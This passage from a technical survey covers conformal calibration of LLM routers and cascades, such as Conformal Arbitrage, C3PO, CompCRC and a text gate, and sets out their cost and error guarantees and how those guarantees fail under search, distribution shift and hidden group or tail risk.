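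Overman and Bayati keep the restricted list as the default for two reasons. When there are hundreds of options, sending the full list would remove much of the saving. And if the Guardian is a safety model, a list that the Primary has already filtered steers the Guardian towards the more helpful options. Neither reason applies to a four-option quiz, so the tutor's operator should probably send the full list.

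### A stronger Primary and a broader test

Replacing GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-4.1-mini made more difference than any change to the routing. GPT-4.1-mini alone was 77.4% accurate and cost $0.126 per 1,000 questions. That is slightly more accurate than the nano-based system at α = 0.10, for less than a third of the cost.

Adding the Guardian to the new Primary still helped. With a budget of 0.05, accuracy rose to 81.6% for $0.265, and the system deferred only 24% of questions. With a budget of 0.025, it matched the Guardian's accuracy of 83.5% for $0.375. The paper's text describes this as 40% of the Guardian's cost, but its figures give 61%, a saving of 39%. The gains over random mixing were 2.1 and 2.6 points, respectively.

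On MMLU, a test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects, the original pair of models gained less. Each trial used 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing. At α = 0.10, the system was 75.3% accurate for $0.416, compared with 82.8% for $0.676 from the Guardian alone. This accuracy was 1.8 points higher than that of random mixing, the largest gain at any budget. At α = 0.25 and α = 0.05, the system was half a point less accurate than random mixing.

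Overman and Bayati suggest that the questions vary more in difficulty between subjects. A single threshold would then fit poorly, because with a lead of 0.5 the Primary might usually be right in history but often wrong in law. An operator with enough labelled questions could calibrate a threshold for each subject, though each calibration set would be smaller.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

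To test the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, Overman and Bayati used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 90,000 prompts with two replies each. Annotators had marked which reply was more helpful and which was safer, and had rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 3. Overman and Bayati kept the 3,552 pairs in which the replies differed in severity and the more helpful reply was not the safer one.

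The Primary was GPT-4.1, instructed to score helpfulness and ignore safety. The Guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower severity label, standing in for a human safety reviewer who never disagrees with the annotators. The loss was excess severity, the severity of the chosen reply minus that of the safer one. Each of the 30 trials used 500 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing.

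The last column divides the average excess severity by the share of pairs that the Primary decided alone. This gives the average for those pairs because, with only two replies, a deferred pair always has zero excess severity.

| System | Chose the more helpful reply | Average excess severity | Deferred | Excess severity per pair the Primary decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% | 0.68 |
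| α = 0.60 | 47.5% | 0.571 | 19% | 0.70 |
| α = 0.50 | 44.3% | 0.482 | 36% | 0.75 |
| α = 0.40 | 39.3% | 0.379 | 52% | 0.79 |
| α = 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 72% | 0.87 |
| α = 0.20 | 27.0% | 0.161 | 82% | 0.90 |
| α = 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 92% | 0.98 |
| Guardian alone | 15.6% | 0.000 | 100% | – |

Average severity was within the budget in every row. At α = 0.30, the system cut excess severity by 64% and chose the more helpful reply 32.5% of the time, down from 51.9%. Choosing randomly between the Primary and the Guardian, with the same average severity, would have selected the more helpful reply 28.8% of the time. The system's 3.7-point gain over random choice was the largest at any budget.

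The last column shows a weakness in the system, which tends to defer the less harmful pairs first. As the budget tightened, the Primary still decided alone the pairs in which it most clearly preferred one reply, and these were more harmful on average. This is probably because a large gap in helpfulness often means that one reply gives detailed help with something dangerous and the other declines.

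The system still beats the coin flip on helpfulness because deferring loses little helpfulness when the Primary rates the two replies almost equally. But at α = 0.30 it deferred 72% of pairs to the Guardian, while a coin flip would reach the same average severity by deferring only 64%. Those extra deferrals would cost the operator money if the Guardian were a hospital pharmacist instead of a free rule.

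The helpfulness figures are also hard to interpret. The Primary's scores matched the annotators' judgements on 51.9% of these pairs, barely more than the 50% expected from choosing at random. GPT-4.1 may have given harmful replies lower scores despite its instructions, or its scores may have reflected a different standard of helpfulness from the annotators'.

The labels are also inconsistent. The Guardian picked the more helpful reply in 15.6% of pairs, although the selection should have left only pairs in which that reply was less safe. In that 15.6%, the severity ratings must have conflicted with the separate judgement of which reply was safer.

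### What selecting the conflict pairs changes

Keeping only pairs in which helpfulness and safety conflict makes the trade-off look harsher than it would be in ordinary use. When the more helpful reply is also the safer one, a Guardian that picks the safer reply loses no helpfulness, but the selection was meant to remove all such pairs. The fall from 51.9% to 32.5% therefore applies to requests where the operator has to choose between helpfulness and safety, and the loss of helpfulness across all traffic would probably be much smaller.

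The selection also affects what the budget protects. The 3,552 pairs are about 4% of the dataset. Suppose an operator's traffic had the same share of conflicts, and the Primary caused no excess severity on the other 96%. The average excess severity would be 0.04 × 0.676 = 0.027, below every budget in the table. Calibrating on all traffic would then set *t* to zero, and the Primary would decide every conflict alone.

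An operator who cares about these cases needs a separate budget for them and a way to recognise them before anyone has labelled the replies. For example, the hospital could calibrate separately on questions about medication doses.

### The largest possible loss

The paper describes this calibration inconsistently. It defines the Guardian's score as 1 for the less severe reply and 0 for the other, so the loss would be 0 or 1 and α would limit how often the system picks the more severe reply. But the results give average severity on a scale from 0 to 3.

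The results suggest that the researchers calibrated on severity rather than on a 0/1 loss. At α = 0.60, the system still deferred 19% of pairs. With a 0/1 loss, it would have needed to defer only if the Primary chose the more severe reply about 60% of the time or more. That seems unlikely, because the Primary chose the more helpful reply, which was usually the more severe one, only 51.9% of the time.

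If the loss can reach 3, the calibration rule should use *B* = 3, but the paper's formula uses *B* = 1. With 500 examples and a budget of 0.30, the correct rule accepts an average calibration loss of up to 0.295 instead of 0.299. The difference hardly matters here because the measured severity was 0.245. With 50 examples, however, the limit would be 0.246 instead of 0.286, so an operator who copied the formula and used a small calibration set could easily exceed the budget.

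Measured severity was well below several of the budgets. Using the wrong *B* cannot explain this, since a smaller *B* makes the rule less cautious. The Primary scored helpfulness to two decimal places, and models often give round numbers, so many pairs may have had the same gap between their scores. Raising *t* past that gap would defer all of them at once, and severity could drop from slightly over the budget to well under it. Asking the Primary for finer scores, or averaging several sets of scores, might let the operator use more of the budget.

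### Where the guarantee applies

The experiments cover only choices from a list. To apply the method to free text, an operator could have a model write several drafts and let the Primary and Guardian choose among them. This would add the cost of writing the drafts, as in best-of-N selection, and someone would have to define a suitable loss and label examples with it. Overman and Bayati leave such losses to future work.

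The guarantee is also relative to the Guardian. If GPT-4.1 is 83.3% accurate, a budget of 0.10 guarantees an expected accuracy of only 73.3%. In the safety test, if one reply has severity 2 and the other has severity 3, choosing the severity-2 reply counts as no loss. An operator could add a standard refusal to every list so the Guardian always has a harmless option. But a Primary that scores helpfulness would rank refusals low, which would raise *t* and increase deferrals.

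*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) also has a model answer only when one candidate remains, but it compares the candidates with the correct answer instead of the Guardian's choice. Each model answers the same question 16 times, and the method keeps the answers that appear often enough. Calibration sets the required frequency so that each model's candidate set misses the correct answer at most a share α of the time. For two models with α = 0.05 each, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 10%, including errors that the larger model would also have made. This bound is easier to explain to a customer than a loss relative to GPT-4.1, but the method needs many more model calls, and the bound does not cover cases where even the last model has several candidates left.

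The budget in Conformal Arbitrage applies to one decision at a time. If an agent makes 20 decisions, each with an expected loss of 0.02, the expected total loss is 0.4. Earlier choices also affect which decisions the agent faces later, so examples of single decisions may not represent those later ones. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, acknowledge that conformal work on language models, including their own, has mostly addressed single-turn interactions, and propose a separate method for agents.

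Extending the approach to more than two models also requires dividing the budget. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a share. Each request can end at only one model, so the errors accepted at each stage add up to the system's total error. The main comparison used three models and a budget of 0.45, which would allow wrong answers to nearly half of all requests, far too many for a homework tutor.

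### A later comparison

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use Conformal Arbitrage as a baseline for their method, which releases or withholds each answer from a single specialist model. Their budget limits the share of errors among released answers, and the method updates its threshold as results come in.

| Test | Budget | Conformal Arbitrage: answers released, errors among them | Khosravi and Huo's method |
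|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.20 | 28.4%, 8.0% | 39.4%, 11.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.05 | 9.0%, 0.3% | 71.7%, 2.6% |
| ARC (school science) | 0.10 | None | 56.2%, 7.8% |

The version of Conformal Arbitrage that Khosravi and Huo tested, which looks far too cautious here, differs from the original. They describe it as setting the threshold with a Clopper–Pearson bound, which is stricter than conformal risk control, and treat it as equivalent to Learn then Test. They also report only whether the system released or withheld an answer. In the original method, a Guardian would have answered the withheld questions, and the budget would have limited the losses across all of them. The comparison is useful to an operator who has one model and no Guardian, but it does not show how well the two-model system would have done on these tests.

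## Cost-saving routers and cascades with error guarantees

Conformal Arbitrage is a kind of cascade because it calls its cheap model on every request. Its budget limits how much accuracy it loses compared with the Guardian. Other routers and cascades limit different things, such as disagreement with people or spending. The savings from any of them depend on how many model calls each request needs.

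### When a cascade is cheaper

A cascade pays for every model it calls. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) divides the cost of a two-model cascade into the weak model's answer, the check that accepts or rejects it, and the strong model's answer after a rejection. If the cascade defers a share *d* of requests, it costs less than always using the strong model when

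$$c_{\text{weak}} + c_{\text{check}} + d\,c_{\text{strong}} < c_{\text{strong}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d < 1 - \frac{c_{\text{weak}} + c_{\text{check}}}{c_{\text{strong}}} .$$

At the earlier prices of $1 and $11 per thousand requests, and with a free check, the cascade saves money if it defers fewer than 91% of requests. Many cascades check an answer by running the weak model on the same request several times and seeing whether the answers agree. With five answers in total, the limit falls to 55%, and with eleven the cascade can never save money.

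A cascade can cost more than a single answer from its largest model. Sun and colleagues ran Conformal Cascade, which takes 16 answers from each model it consults, on a cascade of three open models. It cost 34.6 units per question, compared with 4.8 for a single answer from the largest model.

A router that chooses a model from the request alone needs only one answer per request, so at the same deferral rate *d* it costs less than a cascade by *d* × *c*<sub>weak</sub> plus the cost of the check. This difference is small at Uddin and Bauer's prices, although they argue that running the cheap model on requests that end up with the expensive one cancels the savings. Their router sent 63% of school mathematics problems to GPT-4 and saved 35%. A cascade with a free check and the same deferral rate would have saved about 33%, and its decision to defer could have been based on the cheap model's answer.

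Extra stages make deferral more expensive. In the cascade that Sun and colleagues tested, the models cost 1, 1.67 and 4.76 units, so a request that reaches the last one costs 7.43, or 56% more than sending it there directly. If every request reaches the middle model, the cascade saves money only when fewer than 44% reach the largest.

A cascade that costs less than the largest model is worth building only if it also beats random mixing and any single model of intermediate size.

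### From FrugalGPT to router benchmarks

According to *C3PO* (Valkanas, Pal and colleagues, 2025), FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the first system to show that cascades could cut the cost of language models. In FrugalGPT, a small trained model estimates the probability that an answer is correct. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system returns the answer, and otherwise it calls the next model. RouteLLM (Ong and colleagues, 2024) is a router that learns from people's preferences between models' answers. It predicts from the request alone whether the strong model is needed, and sets its threshold to meet a cost target. Neither system limits how often the cheap model fails on the requests it answers.

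*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later compared ten routing methods, including these two, using 33 models and 21 datasets. Several methods, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did not beat the best single model or reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because the researchers picked it after seeing the results. But the finding agrees with the earlier test in which no commercial router beat a coin flip.

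*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks and found that the best five differed in accuracy by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. One of the simplest, which looks up similar past requests and picks the model that did best on them, came second on average. Yet the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than a perfect router, which would pick a model with a correct answer whenever there is one.

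Some of that gap could come from lucky answers that no router could predict. To check, Lu and colleagues had nine models answer each question ten times and counted a model as correct only if most of its answers were correct. About 93% of the gap remained. Most of it came from questions that at most three of the nine models answered correctly. Routers tended to send these to whichever models were strongest overall, even when a weaker model had the right answer.

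Training on ten times as much data, with larger and fine-tuned text encoders, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need to see part of a model's answer as well as the request, as cascades already do.

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) raises the further question of how much of a router's measured gain remains certain after someone tries many routers and keeps the best. The same question arises when an operator tries many thresholds.

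### Limiting disagreement with people

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduces Cascaded Selective Evaluation, which uses a cascade of models to judge which of two answers is better. A cheap judge gives a verdict if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise the pair goes to a stronger judge. If no judge's confidence is high enough, the system gives no verdict. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its verdicts disagree with the human majority at a rate of at most α.

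To measure confidence, the system shows a judge model a few examples of one annotator's choices, prompts it to predict the next choice, and repeats this for up to five annotators. The confidence score is the average probability of the winning verdict. For GPT-4 on one dataset, this method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 points to under 10.

The calibration starts with the strictest threshold for the first judge and loosens it until the upper bound on disagreement exceeds α. It then does the same for the next judge, using only the examples that earlier judges left undecided. Each of three judges gets a third of the allowed failure probability δ. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it cannot exceed α if each judge's rate is at most α.

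In one test, Jung and colleagues required 85% agreement on comparisons of chatbot answers, with δ = 0.10. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the cascade met the target 91% of the time, compared with 54% for ordinary threshold tuning with GPT-4. The cascade gave a verdict on 63% of pairs, and GPT-4 supplied fewer than a fifth of those verdicts.

However, simulating five annotators made the cascade 2.8 times as expensive as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one annotator, it cost 34% less than GPT-4 and still judged 61% of pairs. The other four added about two points of coverage and more than quadrupled the cost.

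An operator could use such judges to label a calibration set cheaply. But the cascade tends to abstain on pairs that people also disagree about, so its labels would under-represent the hardest cases, and people would still have to label those.

### Limiting the cost of a request

C3PO uses cost instead of accuracy as the guardrail metric. Valkanas and colleagues set a maximum price per request and allow at most a share α of requests to exceed it. Calibration needs no labelled answers because it compares each cheap model's answer with the largest model's. Each model answers five times, and its confidence depends on how well those answers agree.

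The system tries every combination of thresholds on a coarse grid and calculates what each calibration question would have cost under it. With 99 questions and α = 0.10, a combination passes if the 90th-lowest cost is within the limit. The system then chooses the passing combination whose answers differ least from the largest model's on a separate set of questions.

If each model has a fixed price, a four-model cascade has only four possible costs per request, so the limit caps the share of requests that go past a certain model. It also caps the average cost per request. For example, if at most 5% of requests may cost more than one cent, and the full cascade costs five cents, the average cannot exceed 1.2 cents.

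In tests on 15 datasets with two families of models, the share of requests over the price limit exceeded α in one of 300 runs. On competition mathematics problems, a cascade of Llama models reached 62.5% accuracy for $0.0019 per question. Asking the largest model five times and taking the most common answer gave 57% for $0.0053.

The guarantee on answer quality is much weaker. In an example from Valkanas and colleagues with three models and 150 questions, the rate of disagreement with the largest model could be up to 32 percentage points higher under the chosen thresholds than under the best thresholds within the same cost limit. An operator who needs a limit on errors would have to calibrate one separately.

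### Choosing a shortlist of models

*RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk of picking the wrong model by picking several. A router scores each model from the text of the request, and the system calls every model whose score passes a threshold and combines their answers by voting. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that, on average, the selected models leave out every correct model on at most a share α of requests.

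Sometimes no model is correct, so Hao and colleagues add an imaginary "null" model that counts as correct in those cases. If the shortlist contains only the null model, the system declines to answer. If it also contains real models, the system votes among them. When all of those are wrong, the user gets a wrong answer, but the shortlist still counts as a success under the guarantee.

A vote can also go wrong when the shortlist includes a correct model, because two models that make the same mistake can outvote one that is right. On a test of general knowledge in Chinese, the shortlists stayed within a 10% budget, but the system's final accuracy in the main comparison was at best about 51%. The 10% budget is therefore a poor guide to how often users get a right answer.

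Across four tests, the best version averaged 62.1% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for the underlying router alone and 57.1% for the best of the seven small open models. Hao and colleagues emphasise that it made up to 58.6% fewer calls than asking all seven models. That is still about three calls per request, compared with one for the router alone, for a gain of 1.2 points.

### A gate that reads only the request

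The gate in Uddin and Bauer's router converts each request's text into 768 numbers. It then uses logistic regression to estimate whether the request is safe for Mixtral-8x7B, meaning that Mixtral will not make an error that GPT-4 would have avoided. The Clopper–Pearson bound with δ = 0.10 sets the threshold.

The gate was tested on MMLU as well as on the school mathematics problems, which come from GSM8K. The failure rate below is the share of requests sent to Mixtral that were unsafe.

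| Test and budget | Threshold | Sent to Mixtral | Failure rate | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 30% | Calibrated | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| GSM8K, 30% | Ordinary tuning | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| GSM8K, 30% | Fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 35.4% | 97% |
| MMLU, 20% | Calibrated | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| MMLU, 20% | Ordinary tuning | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |
| MMLU, 20% | Fixed at 0.5 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 96% |

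On GSM8K, staying within the budget meant giving up more than a third of the savings from ordinary tuning. Uddin and Bauer call the GSM8K result their key finding, but the evidence for it is limited. They used a single split, in which ordinary tuning sent about 670 test problems to Mixtral. The 31.7% rate therefore has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the true rate could be below 30%. Both models date from 2023, and newer pairs may differ in price and in how predictable their mistakes are.

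The gate was only slightly better than chance. On GSM8K, it sent 36.7% of problems to Mixtral, and sending a random 29% would have caused as many failures overall. On MMLU, it sent 90%, and the equivalent random share is 80%.

Uddin and Bauer also give a test of whether a budget is achievable. Let π be the share of all requests that are safe for the cheap model. Let *q*<sub>safe</sub> be the share of safe requests that the gate sends to it, and *q*<sub>unsafe</sub> the share of unsafe ones. The failure rate is within α when

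$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,q_{\text{unsafe}}}{\pi\,q_{\text{safe}} + (1-\pi)\,q_{\text{unsafe}}} \le \alpha , \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{q_{\text{safe}}}{q_{\text{unsafe}}} \ \ge\ \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\,\alpha} .$$

The right-hand side, the feasibility ratio, is how many times more likely the gate must be to let through a safe request than an unsafe one. If this ratio is 1 or less, the operator can send every request to the cheap model.

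For Mixtral, the required ratio was 1.28 on GSM8K and 1.10 on MMLU. For the programming model Code Llama 34B, it was 10.92 on MMLU, and Uddin and Bauer consider anything above 2 usually out of reach for a gate like theirs. On GSM8K, their gate achieved about 1.4 at the chosen threshold. If the homework tutor allowed only 2% failures among the requests sent to Mixtral, the gate would need a ratio of 27. Even with a ratio of 2, the tutor would have to allow about 21.5% failures. The operator can calculate the required ratio from a sample of graded answers before training a gate.

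### Whether the bound survives a search

With the Clopper–Pearson bound, any single threshold that is over the budget has at most a 10% chance of passing. But Uddin and Bauer check every threshold in the calibration data and use the lowest one that passes, so each bad threshold has a chance to pass by luck. The stated guarantee therefore doesn't fully account for the search, even if the true failure rate falls steadily as the threshold rises.

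Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by using fixed-sequence testing. C3PO has a gap like Uddin and Bauer's, because its guarantee covers a combination of thresholds fixed in advance, but its search may try 1,000 combinations on one calibration set. The single violation in 300 runs suggests, but does not prove, that C3PO is conservative enough in practice to offset this gap.

*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to search two thresholds at once and keep the guarantee. The system answers yes-or-no questions about large collections of documents, such as whether a review mentions a billing problem. A small model, Qwen3-4B, first reads selected passages, then the full document if its confidence is low. GPT-5.5 handles the remaining cases.

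The grid has up to 32 values for the first threshold and 64 for the second, or 2,048 pairs. For each value of the first threshold, the search runs a fixed-sequence test on the values of the second. Each of these 32 sequences gets 1/32 of δ, whereas a Bonferroni correction over all pairs would give each pair only 1/2,048. The operator can then use the cheapest certified pair.

Averaged over 13 tasks, the cascade was 93.8% accurate and sent 14.6% of documents to GPT-5.5. The small model alone was 71.6% accurate, and the best competing cascade was 90.0% accurate. He and colleagues ran each method at only one setting and had not finished checking their cost figures, so it is unclear whether their cascade gives a better trade-off between cost and accuracy. The guarantee also covers agreement with GPT-5.5 rather than accuracy. If the cascade agrees with GPT-5.5 on 90% of documents and GPT-5.5 is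 wrong on 5%, the guaranteed accuracy is only 85%.

### Dividing an error budget among stages

Compositional Conformal Risk Control (CompCRC), from Sun and colleagues, avoids the search problem by certifying the chosen thresholds on fresh data. It uses one set of examples to generate candidate thresholds and divide the error budget among the models, and another to pick the candidate with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy. It then tests each model on its own certification set. A model passes if its accepted errors, as a share of all requests in that set, meet the conformal risk control rule for its part of the budget. The system uses the cascade only if every model passes. The expected rate of accepted errors, averaged over possible certification sets, is then at most α.

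The tests used Llama-3.2-3B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B, in that order. The main error budget was 45%, split into 26.3% for Llama, 13.2% for GLM and 5.5% for Qwen. On MMLU, Llama had 81 accepted errors among 318 certification questions, one below the maximum allowed. At a budget of 30%, both Llama and GLM failed. An operator who sees which model failed knows where to tighten a threshold or replace a model.

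The table compares CompCRC at the 45% budget with two of its models used alone. A cost of 1 is the average cost of a simple confidence-based cascade on the same test.

| Test | CompCRC: accuracy, cost | GLM-4-9B alone | Qwen3-14B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3%, 1.29 | 85.0%, 1.10 | 88.3%, 3.14 |
| GSM8K | 75.3%, 1.11 | 86.7%, 1.05 | 91.7%, 3.00 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 65.0%, 1.11 | 69.3%, 1.07 | 75.0%, 3.06 |

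GLM alone was more accurate and cheaper than the certified cascade on all three tests. The lowest error budgets that CompCRC could certify were 35%, 30% and 40%, while GLM's error rates were 15%, 13% and 31%, respectively. An operator with these models should use GLM for everything or start the cascade with GLM.

Sun and colleagues report that CompCRC's rate of accepted errors was 1.3 to 2 percentage points lower than that of a version with one budget for the whole cascade. With 300 test questions per dataset, that is four to six questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

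The guarantee also doesn't cover errors from two fallbacks. If no model is confident enough, the system returns the most confident answer it has. If certification fails, the system switches to a fallback policy. Wrong answers from either fallback don't count toward the error budget. In the tests, the first fallback was used on no more than 1% of questions.

Sun and colleagues highlight a 45% budget because both versions passed at that level on all three datasets. But an operator who keeps raising the budget until the cascade passes is running another search, and choosing the budget this way can also break the guarantee.

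On MMLU, accepted errors came to about 40% on the certification sets but only 17% on the test set, a much larger gap than chance would explain. The two samples probably contained different mixes of questions, which would violate the guarantee's requirement that they be exchangeable. The certification questions were harder, which made the system more cautious than necessary. Had they been easier than the test questions, the system could have approved a cascade that exceeds its budget.

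### What each method promises

In the table, a guarantee "on average" holds when averaged over all possible calibration sets, while one "with high probability" holds for the operator's own calibration set, except with probability δ.

| Method | What it uses to choose | What it limits | Type of promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Arbitrage | The cheap model's score for each option, as text | Loss compared with the Guardian | On average |
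| Cascaded Selective Evaluation (Jung and colleagues) | Token probabilities from each judge | Disagreement with people, among verdicts given | With high probability |
| C3PO (Valkanas and colleagues) | Several text answers from each model called | Share of requests over a price limit | On average, for thresholds fixed in advance |
| RACER (Hao and colleagues) | The request | Shortlists that miss every correct model | On average |
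| Text gate (Uddin and Bauer) | The request | Avoidable errors among requests sent to the cheap model | With high probability, for a threshold fixed in advance |
| CascadeFilter (He and colleagues) | Token probabilities from the small model | Disagreement with the large model, over a fixed collection | With high probability |
| CompCRC (Sun and colleagues) | Token probabilities from each model called | Accepted errors, as a share of all requests | On average |

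## When the budget is not respected

A system can exceed its budget even when the operator has followed the calibration rule. The model may be unable to meet the budget, or the requests may have changed since calibration. A system can also meet its budget and still do harm that does not show up in the average or the labels.

### Budgets the model cannot meet

A model with an error rate μ above the budget α must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers for the rest to meet the budget. For the 72-billion-parameter model in Kotte's name-extraction test, with an error rate of 24% and a budget of 10%, this minimum was 15.6%. With 240 wrong answers in every 1,000, even an operator who could identify every error would have to withhold 156 of them, leaving 84 errors among 844 answers, or just under 10%. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family had an error rate of 42% and would have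 to withhold at least 35.6%.

Real systems withhold more than the minimum because their confidence scores are imperfect. If the score had no relation to the errors, any selection of answers would be about 24% wrong, and the operator would have to withhold everything. In Kotte's name-extraction tests, scores based on token probabilities separated good outputs from bad ones only slightly better than chance. Checking agreement with ten extra answers worked better but cost much more.

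The minimum changes when a Guardian answers the withheld cases and the budget covers errors on all requests. If the Guardian receives a share *d* of all requests and gets a share *g* of those wrong, the total error is at least (μ − *d*) + *gd*, so

$$d \ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-g} .$$

In the example, a perfect Guardian would have to take at least 14% of requests, and one that is wrong on 30% of the requests it takes would have to take at least 20%. If the budget instead covers only the answers the cheap model gives alone, the original minimum of 15.6% still applies.

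Conformal Arbitrage counts only the errors that the Guardian would have avoided, so the minimum deferral rate is the rate of those errors minus the budget α. On TruthfulQA, the Guardian was 27.4 percentage points more accurate than the Primary, so at least 27.4% of the Primary's answers were avoidable errors. A budget of 0.10 therefore required deferring at least 17.4% of questions. The system deferred 62%, so a better confidence score could avoid many of those deferrals.

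With 1,000 labelled examples, sampling error could make the minimum look about four points higher than it is. If the minimum still exceeds the budget after allowing for that, the operator needs a better model or a looser budget. The 72-billion-parameter model could release every answer at a budget of 30%, but few hospitals would accept that many errors.

### Traffic that changes

Calibration also assumes that new requests resemble the calibration examples. Kotte tested what happens when they don't by choosing thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. Name-extraction models went from newswire to social media or Wikipedia, and question-answering models went from trivia to Google queries. The error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% budget in 14 of 16 transfers. In the other two, the system released almost nothing.

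Part of the problem was that the budget was unachievable. The models got 40% to 84% of the new cases wrong, so any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers. A fixed threshold cannot detect that a budget is unachievable.

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold after each outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for prediction sets, which list the plausible answers to a question. For a deferral threshold *t*, the same idea gives

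$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \gamma\,(L_i - \alpha) ,$$

where *L*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the system released a wrong answer to request *i* and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.005, each error raises the threshold by 0.0045 and each other request lowers it by 0.0005. The threshold therefore stays level when one request in ten produces an error. A larger step responds faster to change but makes the threshold less stable.

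Gibbs and Candès prove that their method's long-run error rate approaches the budget no matter how the data change. In tests on predictions of stock-market volatility, its error rate stayed close to the budget through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed method's did not. But with their step size of 0.005 and a 10% budget, the guarantee still allows the average error rate to differ from the budget by up to 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000.

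Khosravi and Huo explain why meeting a budget on average over the long run may not be enough. In their example, a hospital's contract requires that an automatic check flag no more than 5% of released answers, and the limit applies continuously. A cluster of flagged answers in the first month breaches the contract even if later months are good.

The update also requires finding out whether each released answer was right. Software can check a homework tutor's arithmetic immediately, but a hospital may not learn for weeks that an answer was wrong, if it ever does. The method counts a withheld answer as no loss, so it controls errors as a share of all requests, not of released answers.

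Kotte reports that an adaptive method also missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers, at each of seven step sizes. This is weak evidence against adaptive conformal inference because the formula in the paper has the wrong sign, so an error lowers the threshold and the system releases more answers. The experiments appear to have used this version, since on four transfers the method withheld only 1% to 3% of answers although about half or more of the released ones were wrong. A correct version would have withheld far more, but it still would not have guaranteed the error rate among released answers.

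Kotte also tested a monitor with an anytime-valid guarantee, which holds no matter how often the operator checks it. For each candidate threshold, the monitor tracks the average error of all the answers that would have passed, adds a margin for chance, and releases answers only if the sum is within the budget. It met the target on all 16 transfers, but only by withholding almost all answers. On easier data, it released 65% to 97% of answers. The 97% came from a budget of 40%, at which about a quarter of the released answers were wrong.

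The monitor uses the correctness of every answer, withheld or released, so the operator needs an automatic check or a label for each request. Even then, the monitor can react late. After 1,000 checked answers without an error, it could release a few dozen wrong ones in a row before the running average of errors rose enough to stop it.

Several easier measures help with milder changes. If questions about medication made up 10% of the calibration set but now make up 30% of requests, the operator can give each of those examples nearly four times the weight of any other to bring them to 30% of the total. This reweighting fails if medication questions have become harder. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends calibrating separately on ordinary data and on data that imitates the expected change, then using the stricter threshold. It also recommends watching for changes in the mix of the model's predictions,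 which requires no labels. Finally, it advises reporting how many cases a system answers alongside how often it exceeds its budget, because a system can avoid all errors by answering nothing.

Users can also change the traffic by reacting to the system. If the tutor refuses one wording of a request, students will try others, and the examples collected before launch will no longer be typical. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that recalibrates repeatedly as people respond, with a proof that the risk stays controlled throughout. The paper tests the method on predictions of credit default. The operator has to collect new labels each round, and the guarantee depends on assumptions about how people respond. It may not cover someone who deliberately searches for the system's mistakes.

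### Averages that hide groups and severe harm

An average error rate of 5% could mean 2% for nine-tenths of users and 32% for the rest, since 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. If the smaller group is nurses asking about children's doses, the hospital would not consider its budget met.

The operator can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, but this requires many more labels. To certify a 5% budget with 90% confidence, the operator needs at least 45 examples from each group, with no failures. Collecting 45 from a group that makes up a tenth of traffic takes about 450 random requests. To be 90% confident that ten groups are all within the budget, the operator needs at least 90 examples from each.

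*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents' calls to software tools, where some fields matter more than others (a wrong payee is worse than a wrong subject line). Separate thresholds for each kind of field stayed within the budget in every test on unfamiliar tools, while a single overall threshold did so in only half. However, an operator can only protect the groups it has defined.

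Averages can also hide rare but severe harm. If every harmful answer counts as a loss of 1, a rude remark counts as much as advice to take a fatal dose. The operator could set a second budget of 0.1% for severe harm, but conformal risk control would then need at least 999 labelled examples, even if none showed a severe failure. Certifying the limit with 90% confidence would take at least 2,302 examples, again with no severe failures.

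If the labels record severity, the operator can instead limit the average severity of the worst answers, such as the worst 5%. Statisticians call this average conditional value at risk. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) calibrates such a limit without retraining the model. Stricter limits require generating more candidate answers for each request.

Developers who can retrain a model can limit harm on every training example. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each example its own penalty weight for harm, λ<sub>i</sub>, which rises while the model violates the limit on that example. A constraint on average harm uses one weight for all examples, so it penalizes harm too heavily on easy examples and too lightly on hard ones.

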